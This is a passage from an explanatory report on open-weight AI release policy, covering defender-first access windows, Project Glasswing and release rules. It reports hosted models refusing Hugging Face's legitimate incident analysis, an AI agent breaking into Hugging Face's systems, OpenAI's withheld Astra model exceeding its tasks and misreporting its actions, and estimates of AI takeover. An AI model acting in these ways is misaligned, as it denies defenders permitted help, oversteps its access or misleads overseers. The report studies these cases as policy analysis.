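where e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year, that chance is 39% for the attackers in the main example and 50% for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers λ is close to zero, so release adds almost the full value of the model.

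If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and attackers slowly (λ = 0.2), the result reverses, and after a year release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Release can also favour attackers who find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Even when release adds more to defenders, it may do more harm than good, since a small increase in the number of attackers can do more damage than a large increase in protection prevents.

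### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model and the public does not. It helps only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

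μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers, however long that takes. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

Commey gives an example of a one-year window that is nearly useless. On average, the defenders need two years to deploy protection (μ = 0.5), and the attackers need three months to find a substitute (λ = 4). The chance of success is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.11. The table compares this with the rates from Commey's main example, in which defenders deploy protection in about five months.

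| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11.0% |
| 2 years | 3 months | Unlimited | 11.1% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 1 year | 70% |

A longer hold barely helps slow defenders, because attackers will probably have a substitute model long before those defenders finish. Faster defenders would gain a great deal from a year-long hold but very little from a two-week one like Z.ai's.

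The formula leaves out some ways a window can fail, such as a leak by one of the selected defenders or a fix that does not work. It may also be too pessimistic, because it allows attackers to find a substitute on the first day. Suppose that, on average, defenders need 63 days and attackers need four months. If the attackers' wait varies as Commey assumes, defenders finish first about 66% of the time, even with an unlimited window. If attackers always need exactly four months, the figure rises to about 85%. Open-weight models have followed closed ones at fairly regular intervals, so the truth may lie between these figures for attackers who rely on public releases, though theft is less predictable.

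### Which release policy does best

Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus their harm. The harm depends on how far attackers' capability exceeds defenders', on misuse by opportunistic attackers, and on a one-time penalty for publishing weights that nobody can recall. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, such as the amount of misuse and the speed of each group, and counted how often each policy did best. Commey then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

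| Policy | Share of settings where it does best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Give selected defenders access, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep access controlled, for example by hosting the model | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares, including the 43.6% for publishing, describe the settings that Commey chose to try, not the probability that a choice is right. They also depend heavily on the ranges used. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of settings with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, where it almost ties for first place.

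Individual inputs matter just as much. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest quarter of sophisticated attackers and the fastest, and from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of release increase. Deciding which policy is better therefore requires asking about misuse and benefits at least as much as about how soon attackers will find a substitute.

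Default safeguards do well in these results even though Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them. They still deter some opportunistic users, who are less likely to bother removing them. In the main example, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. If they deterred few people and obstructed many defenders, publishing the model without them would be better.

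Commey chose all these inputs as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute, how many people attack only because a model is freely available, or how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. Commey also kept the discount rate at 35% a year throughout, so a benefit five years away counts for only about 17% of its value, and always assumed that more open policies bring at least as much general benefit as more restricted ones. The model is most useful as a list of things to measure before claiming that a hold protects anyone.

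### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

Defenders can be unable to use a capable model even when it is on sale. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services. According to Commey, these models refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploits, which their safeguards treated as a request for an attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies.

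Hugging Face did not name the services that refused, and one incident cannot show how often this happens or how much time defenders lose. But it shows that a hosted model may not be an adequate substitute, even for defenders who can pay for it. Hugging Face recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a self-hosted model as a fallback. Commey also suggests an emergency mode, in which a provider lifts some restrictions for responders whose identity it has checked.

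GLM-5.2 was then about a month old and trailed the best closed models by several months, yet it was good enough for the job. Defenders who can use an older open-weight model lose less when a developer withholds the newest one. This strengthens the case for withholding it, provided earlier weights remain available.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated and, according to The Next Web, thinks attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Few hospitals employ people who can set up a large model during an emergency, as Hugging Face does.

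### When each release becomes the next baseline

A developer that measures marginal risk against the latest open-weight model can always find that its own release adds little. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning for gpt-oss. Each later developer can then cite the release before its own. If each release added 5% to attackers' ability, ten releases would compound to a 63% increase.

ExploitBench scores rose quickly in the summer of 2026. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3, which was less than two months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and about 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June.

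A reviewer can limit this problem by also comparing each release with a fixed date, such as the start of the year, and reporting the total change since then. But this comparison cannot show who is responsible for the change. If three rivals will publish similar models next month, one developer that holds back gains only a month's delay, even though all four holding back would achieve much more. Marginal risk measures the effect of a single decision, so it gives little guidance to governments or groups of developers who could act together. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, which would have exempted all three of these.

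### Attackers with no substitute and defenders with a few months

Even if a state agency can get a similar model by stealing weights from a laboratory or training on a rival's outputs, opportunistic attackers cannot. Publishing a model gives them a capability they would otherwise lack, and they may far outnumber state agencies. The amount of harm depends on whether they use it. Sanabria's evidence suggests that many still do well with old methods, but a model that ran a whole attack cheaply would attract people who lack the skill for those methods.

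A delay can also help even if every attacker eventually finds a substitute. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, and Anthropic gave defenders this access through Project Glasswing. The lag of four to seven months is roughly two to three times the 63 days that organisations usually take to install a fix. Many could therefore repair a known flaw before an open-weight model matched the closed model that found it. The same period would be far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, or to replace hospital equipment that no longer receives updates.

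These months help only if defenders use them, so Commey proposes tying the length of a hold to results, such as tested fixes and the number of protected systems. Commey also points out that a company earns money from keeping a model on its own servers whether or not the hold protects anyone, so it has a reason to overstate the security benefit. A company that gains customers by publishing weights has a reason to understate it.

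### Alexander and Greenblatt on when open release matters

If waiting delays some attackers for only a few months, opponents of open release have to decide which releases are worth opposing. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) takes a neutral position in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Open weights let people own their AI outright instead of depending on a company's rules, which he considers a serious benefit, but they also make it impossible to keep criminals from using the models. He expects open release to become unsustainable eventually, but sees no need to campaign for a ban now.

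The argument rests on Alexander's view that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster and then overreacts to the first small one. Campaigning early uses up political goodwill, so it makes sense only if acting after that first disaster would be too late. That is true of an AI system trying to take power from people, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, and people could need years to prepare. It is not true of criminal hacking, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

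Alexander also applies the test to bioterrorism. Most such attacks have killed nobody, and AI would presumably double attackers' effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold. An early attack with a few victims would then alarm governments in time. Alexander admits that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for any warning to come. If there were one competent attempt every five years on average, and AI took two years to go from doubling effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt in those two years would be about 67%. Alexander replies that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent.

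Published weights expose another weakness in the argument. A ban after the first disaster could prevent later releases, but it could not recall the model that the attackers had used or any other model already online. Governments would have to act while the available models were still fairly harmless. The six-month lead that Alexander gives closed models could help, because their developers could warn of a danger before it reached open-weight models. But governments would have to respond to the warning without waiting for a disaster, and Alexander doubts they would.

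In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year, compared with a world where only closed models with strong safeguards have that ability. The estimate is very uncertain. Most of the deaths would come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt puts that increase at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or deadlier pandemics.

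Greenblatt estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Greenblatt still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to make later, far more powerful AI safer and the public would become more aware of the dangers. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI will take control from people at roughly 30%, and estimates that AI will kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged across all outcomes.

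With a world population of about eight billion, that 20% is 1.6 billion deaths. A release that reduced this toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of the estimated deaths from biological weapons. The conclusion depends on a tiny effect that nobody can measure. It would reverse if open weights instead raised the toll by the same fraction by helping outsiders build dangerous AI slightly sooner. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the full-size DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

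Greenblatt does not recommend publishing these models and says it would be aggressive for a company to do so alone. But Greenblatt advises people worried about losing control of AI not to use their influence to oppose releases at this level. Greenblatt also rejects opposing early releases to set a precedent, since these people would be putting a lot into fighting for a position they may not believe. Greenblatt says they should instead press companies to keep their safety promises, remove virology from training data and support stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

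Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful overall once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can copy itself and survive without human help. Releasing a model that greatly accelerated research into new biological weapons would probably also be harmful overall. The existence of a substitute would be a poor excuse for releasing such a model, because the first developer to release one would create the substitute that everyone else could then cite.

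## Giving defenders access first

A developer that opens a defender-first window gives selected organisations early access to a model, to delay attackers without delaying all defenders. The idea comes from software security, where researchers have long handled individual flaws this way.

### From secret flaws to secret models

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it (the vendor) and keeps the flaw secret from everyone else for a set time. The limit is usually 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension. The researcher then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. This practice is called coordinated disclosure.

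*Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses the economics of when to publish a software flaw. Publishing immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone could fix it. Keeping it secret indefinitely would let the vendor put off the work, because its customers lose more from attacks than it does. The best deadline for publication is therefore long enough for the vendor to write a fix but short enough to keep it from delaying.

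*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for early access for defenders to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must fix it before somebody else finds it independently. Once the fix is out, users must install it before attackers can work out the flaw from it.

Two strangers using the same AI model can find the same software flaw in the same week, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less once good enough models are widely available. Models can also quickly turn a published fix into a working exploit, as Claude Mythos Preview did with a Firefox fix in under an hour. Landolt and colleagues therefore move the decision about who gets early access from the person who finds a flaw to the company that builds the model. The company can choose who first gets a model that is better at finding flaws.

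### The defender's longer path

Their paper models this choice as a game with three players. A developer announces how many weeks a new model will be available only to defenders. A defender and an attacker then compete over the same software flaws. In each weekly round, they each make one attempt at one step.

An attacker who finds a flaw and builds an exploit can then attack every week, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to write, test and publish a fix, then wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues use the average repair time of 63 days, so a published fix reaches about another 11% of machines each week and covers all of them after nine weeks. Attackers can also find the flaw by working backwards from the published fix.

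The chance of success at each step depends on the player's AI model. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 26% chance per week of building an exploit, so this takes 3.8 weeks on average. The comparison below adds up the average time each step takes for a single flaw.

| Model that both sides use | Attacker's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to a published fix |
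|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Better models speed up both the attacker and the defender, but they help the attacker more, and no model shortens the nine weeks that users take to install a fix. With GPT-4o, the defender finishes first on average, but with Mythos Preview, the attacker is three weeks ahead.

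If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, the defender publishes a fix after 10.2 weeks and the attacker has an exploit after 11.7. The defender is now slightly ahead. When the average attacker is ready, the average fix has been out for a week and a half and covers about a sixth of machines.

The paper's main finding is that defenders' welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and hardly at all on the level they share. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's total loss fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on completely unpatched machines. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone doesn't help much either, because it leaves both sides with Opus 4.6 and the attacker still ahead.

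For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the developer's best choice was to give defenders access 24 rounds, or 168 days, before everyone else. Attack frequency was 0.34 if the developer released the model to everyone at once and 0.27 with this head start, about a fifth lower. The defender's loss fell by 3.48, about a quarter.

### How firm the 168 days are

The best length for the window depends heavily on how much is lost with each week of delay, and Landolt and colleagues had no data on that. They assumed a loss of 0.05 a week, which is within the range where the choice is not obvious. A 24-week window then loses 1.2 and saves 3.48. If the weekly loss were above about 0.145, the same window would do more harm than good, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The best length also depends on the number of flaws, and is 12 weeks with one flaw instead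 of two. Their model can handle at most three flaws, while real defenders with a new AI model may face thousands.

Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances of success by asking GPT-5.1 to judge them from published test results in five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They then varied the estimates by as much as the five roles had disagreed. Giving defenders access first for some period was best in 80% to 95% of these trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. But the five roles probably share the same errors because one model played them all, so their disagreement likely understates the true uncertainty.

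Two of the panel's estimates can be checked against events, and both look too slow. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a published fix into an exploit. In the Firefox component that Xiao and colleagues tested, it did so for eight of 18 fixes in about 12 hours. The panel's figures also imply that defenders take almost seven weeks to write, test and publish a fix after someone finds a flaw. Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, though that average covers only flaws fixed by May. If both sides are faster than the panel thought, a window could still help, but its best length might be quite different.

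The most important assumption is that the attacker has no substitute for Mythos Preview during the window. In the model, the attacker uses Opus 4.6 until the developer releases Mythos Preview. A rival's release, a theft or a successful jailbreak would end the defender's advantage early. Commey's formula for the chance that defenders finish first allows for this possibility. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work.

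Some of the paper's simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which no real security team can do. Others exaggerate the harm, because the attacker cares only about damage, not cost. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the number of days. In the paper's model, the defender's speed in writing and testing fixes also affects the outcome more than any other ability, so a developer might achieve more by helping partners with repairs than by giving them more weeks of early access.

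### Liability and the attacker's hurry

Early access helps only if defenders use it, and a company may not put much effort into using it if a breach would harm other people instead. One remedy is to make the company pay for that harm. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks how such liability should work when defenders get access first.

In this model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs only one to break in. An early-access window gives the bank time to search alone, and liability determines how hard it searches.

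Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly has a reason to hurry, because every repair leaves fewer flaws to use. Suppose full liability leads the bank to spend another $10 million on security, which would prevent $14 million of harm if the attacker kept searching at the same pace. If the attacker speeds up and the extra spending prevents only $8 million of harm, it costs society $2 million more than it saves.

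A longer window changes this because the attacker can't respond to the bank's efforts while shut out. Strong incentives then lead the bank to make repairs without starting a race, and if the window is long enough, full liability is best. But a long window also delays the model's benefits to everyone else. If those lost benefits are large, the best policy may be a short window with partial liability, or even immediate release.

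Gans's results apply when the bank has few flaws to begin with, but many companies with old software have more. The model also gives a reason to doubt that better AI always calls for longer periods of early access. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, early access is worthwhile in more situations, but the bank also finishes its own search sooner.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic ran the largest test of the idea so far, Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026 with 11 other launch partners. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the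 model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

The early discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic later put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

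These totals come from Anthropic and its partners, but public records of flaws allow an independent check. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 participating companies and organisations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from its models. It estimates that after the launch, the participants published more than twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, or about 36 more each per month. Their own security teams found about four flaws a month per firm before they got access and 32 afterwards. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the participants' increase up to the end of May was only about 40%, and this estimate is much less certain. The larger estimate may be partly due to the Chinese firms being smaller and following different disclosure rules.

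The effect on attacks is harder to detect. Attackers used about 6.5 of the participants' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. So attackers weren't using most of the extra flaws. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change, so they cannot confirm or refute the one-fifth reduction in Landolt and colleagues' model. No one knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

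### When the advantage ended

How long the participants stayed ahead depends on what counts as a comparable model. The table uses scores on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-building. The GLM-5.3 score is Z.ai's own, and Mosk collected the others from CAISI and OpenAI.

| Model | Who could use it | Days after 7 April | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 0 | 57.2 |
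| GPT-5.5 | The public, with limits on risky requests | 16 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with limits on risky requests | 51 | 38.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public, with strong safeguards | 63 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone who downloaded it | 70 | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone who downloaded it | About 146 | 54.4 |

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public after nine weeks, with safeguards meant to block attacks. An attacker who wanted a similar model without a provider watching had to wait about 21 weeks for GLM-5.3. That is close to the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend, but Anthropic did not plan it. Z.ai's schedule determined when this part of the advantage ended. A CyberScoop article argued that, for this reason, limits on access can only be temporary.

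The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If so, early access to it gave defenders hardly any advantage. The government tests suggest that Mythos was better at building exploits, but finding flaws is a different skill, and companies without Mythos found many flaws with public models.

Under its partner programme for GLM-5.3, Z.ai planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks, but a defender in Landolt and colleagues' model needs at least four weekly rounds to publish a single fix. Z.ai's partners had tested GLM-5.3 before the announcement, so their head start was somewhat longer than two weeks.

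The partners named in reports of Z.ai's programme were Chinese, while Anthropic excludes Chinese and Russian companies from Glasswing. The same software is often used in countries that a programme leaves out. Chinese rules also forbid researchers to share details of a flaw with foreign organisations other than the vendor, according to Mosk, which limits how far Chinese partners can coordinate repairs abroad.

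### Repairs that fall behind

Critics often say that Glasswing finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its separate effort to scan open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged as possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
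| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so not all reports went through the same stages. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard had shown 421 fixes in early September. At that pace, fixing the rest of the reported flaws would take more than three years.

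The actual situation could be better or worse, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports do not deserve a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity, of VulnCheck, also found that Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Bad reports and inflated ratings waste the time of maintainers, whose capacity limits the whole effort. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

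More worryingly, VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. If so, attackers with similar models could find them too, which undermines coordinated disclosure because it depends on attackers not finding flaws before they are fixed.

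Companies that repair their own software have done better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Mosk found that large vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by one independent programme, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but this finding covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and published. Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many flaws may still have been waiting for repair.

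Nobody has counted how many of the fixes reached users. Anthropic's dashboard tracks fixes only until maintainers publish them, and Mosk's data do not show who installed them. Firefox updates automatically, so most of its 271 fixes probably reached users soon, but organisations install fixes much more slowly.

### Who gets left out

The organisations that most need protection are often the least able to use early access. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software and have too few security staff, so giving them a better tool for finding flaws would do little good. The think tank Aspen Digital argues that the US government has concentrated on restricting models when it should have been helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves.

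Supporters can reply that small organisations benefit indirectly. A hospital doesn't need Mythos Preview if Microsoft uses it to repair Windows, although the hospital still has to install the update. Some of the benefit may also spread through independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software. Mosk estimates that Glasswing cut reports of flaws in participants' software by 57% among researchers who had worked only on that software. The same people reported roughly 2.5 times as many flaws elsewhere. They seem to have moved to software where they weren't competing with Mythos, though part of the decline may have begun earlier.

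Early access can also favour large companies. R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, objects that both Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme began with big, well-known firms, so small security companies had to compete against rivals with better tools. A developer can defend the choice on security grounds, because fixing one widely used operating system protects more people than fixing a thousand minor programs. That reasoning is weaker for a large bank or security company whose software few others use.

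Anthropic widened the programme in stages. It added about 150 organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later it set up a $35 million fund to give free use to organisations securing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it opened applications for three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks on a customer's systems, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards.

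On a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for people with Defense Access and none for people with Red Team Access, who completed 34. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had proposed a similar system, in which a developer blocks risky requests from most users but allows them from verified security researchers. It also warned that developers who fear liability might be reluctant to give many people such access without policymakers' approval.

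### Leaks

Each additional partner is another route by which outsiders could gain access to the model. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports that people had used Mythos without permission despite the tight restrictions. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has an independent 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in six months is about 26% with 50 partners and about 70% with 200. Adding partners to answer complaints about narrow access therefore increases the risk of a leak.

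Glasswing's partners used the model through hosted services, so if someone stole a partner's login, Anthropic could close the account. But hosting doesn't protect a partner's list of unfixed flaws, which a thief could exploit without the model. That list grows whenever flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

Anthropic limits this risk for its open-source findings by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic had found it. It usually publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix. This precaution prevents outsiders from judging most of the results while they still matter. Schneier complains that Anthropic is asking people to trust it.

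### Biology

Early access works in software because defenders can fix a flaw once someone has found it. Nobody can remove people's susceptibility to a virus in the same way, so a vaccine developer with early access to a dangerous model would learn about new threats but still need a separate vaccine for each one. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but were authorised about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Open-weight models take less time than that to match closed models at hacking. Attackers could also choose a pathogen that nobody had prepared for.

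Some biological defences can be updated quickly, like software. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. With early access to a model, they could test whether it designs sequences that their checks miss, and update the checks before the model's public release. This would help only against attackers who order from companies that make such checks. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would work against many pathogens, but installing ventilation and manufacturing masks takes far longer than updating a program.

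The warning part of coordinated disclosure is easier to apply to AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early warning system for AI abilities that people could use for hacking or for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Health officials and DNA companies could receive a warning without getting access to the model.

A leak would be harder to repair in biology than in cybersecurity. A stolen exploit loses its value as people install the fix, but the design of a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades. A developer would therefore want far fewer partners than Glasswing had and a much longer period of early access. For the most dangerous abilities, that period might have to last for years, which would in effect be a decision not to release them.

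## Rules proposed for release decisions

Developers, researchers and campaigners have proposed general rules for deciding whether to release a model. They disagree most about what to do when evidence is missing. A developer who must prove that a release is safe would then have to keep the model private, but could release it if a government or a critic had to prove that it was dangerous.

### Hold until safeguards match capability

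Under the most cautious rule, a developer holds a model back until its safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do. OpenAI applied a version of this rule to two models in 2026, with opposite results.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming GPT-6 Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, but the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks,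 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, and it was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September the company said it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model fell short on behaviour, going beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not tell people which actions it had and had not taken.

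Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but of little use for long tasks.

Several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI's information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. A developer therefore needs new tests, as well as better scores on the old ones, before ending a hold.

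Anthropic applied the rule at an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the first main part of training a model. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the models reliably act as their developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and kept its existing models available, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining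 to January*.

The six weeks were not a hold on a finished model, although some news reports described them that way. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a separate passage in which the essay mentions such a hold. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

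Delaying training and delaying release protect against different dangers. Nobody can steal a model that does not exist yet, and it cannot misbehave during internal use. But the developer also cannot test it, so they learn less about it from a delay before training than from a delay after training.

Under this rule the developer bears the burden of proof and ends the hold once its safeguards pass. Amodei accepts that people lose benefits in the meantime. The rule sets no limit on that loss, which depends on how hard the safety problems are. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't argue for this optimism. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead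 over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland expects that an international agreement would also be needed.

### Let the evidence decide how open to be

The AI company Thinking Machines used a comparative rule when it published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It mainly considered how much risk they would add beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of tests.

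- The company's own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it, and their response to harmful requests. Some of these requests used text, images or audio in 17 languages, paired with harmless look-alikes.
- Four outside organisations tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the models might scheme or sabotage their work.
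- The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking.

The results were similar to those of existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

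The fine-tuning was a weaker test than OpenAI's on gpt-oss because it removed refusals without training the models in biology and hacking. A determined attacker might therefore get more out of Inkling than these results suggest. The release decision was also fairly easy, because neither model was among the most capable.

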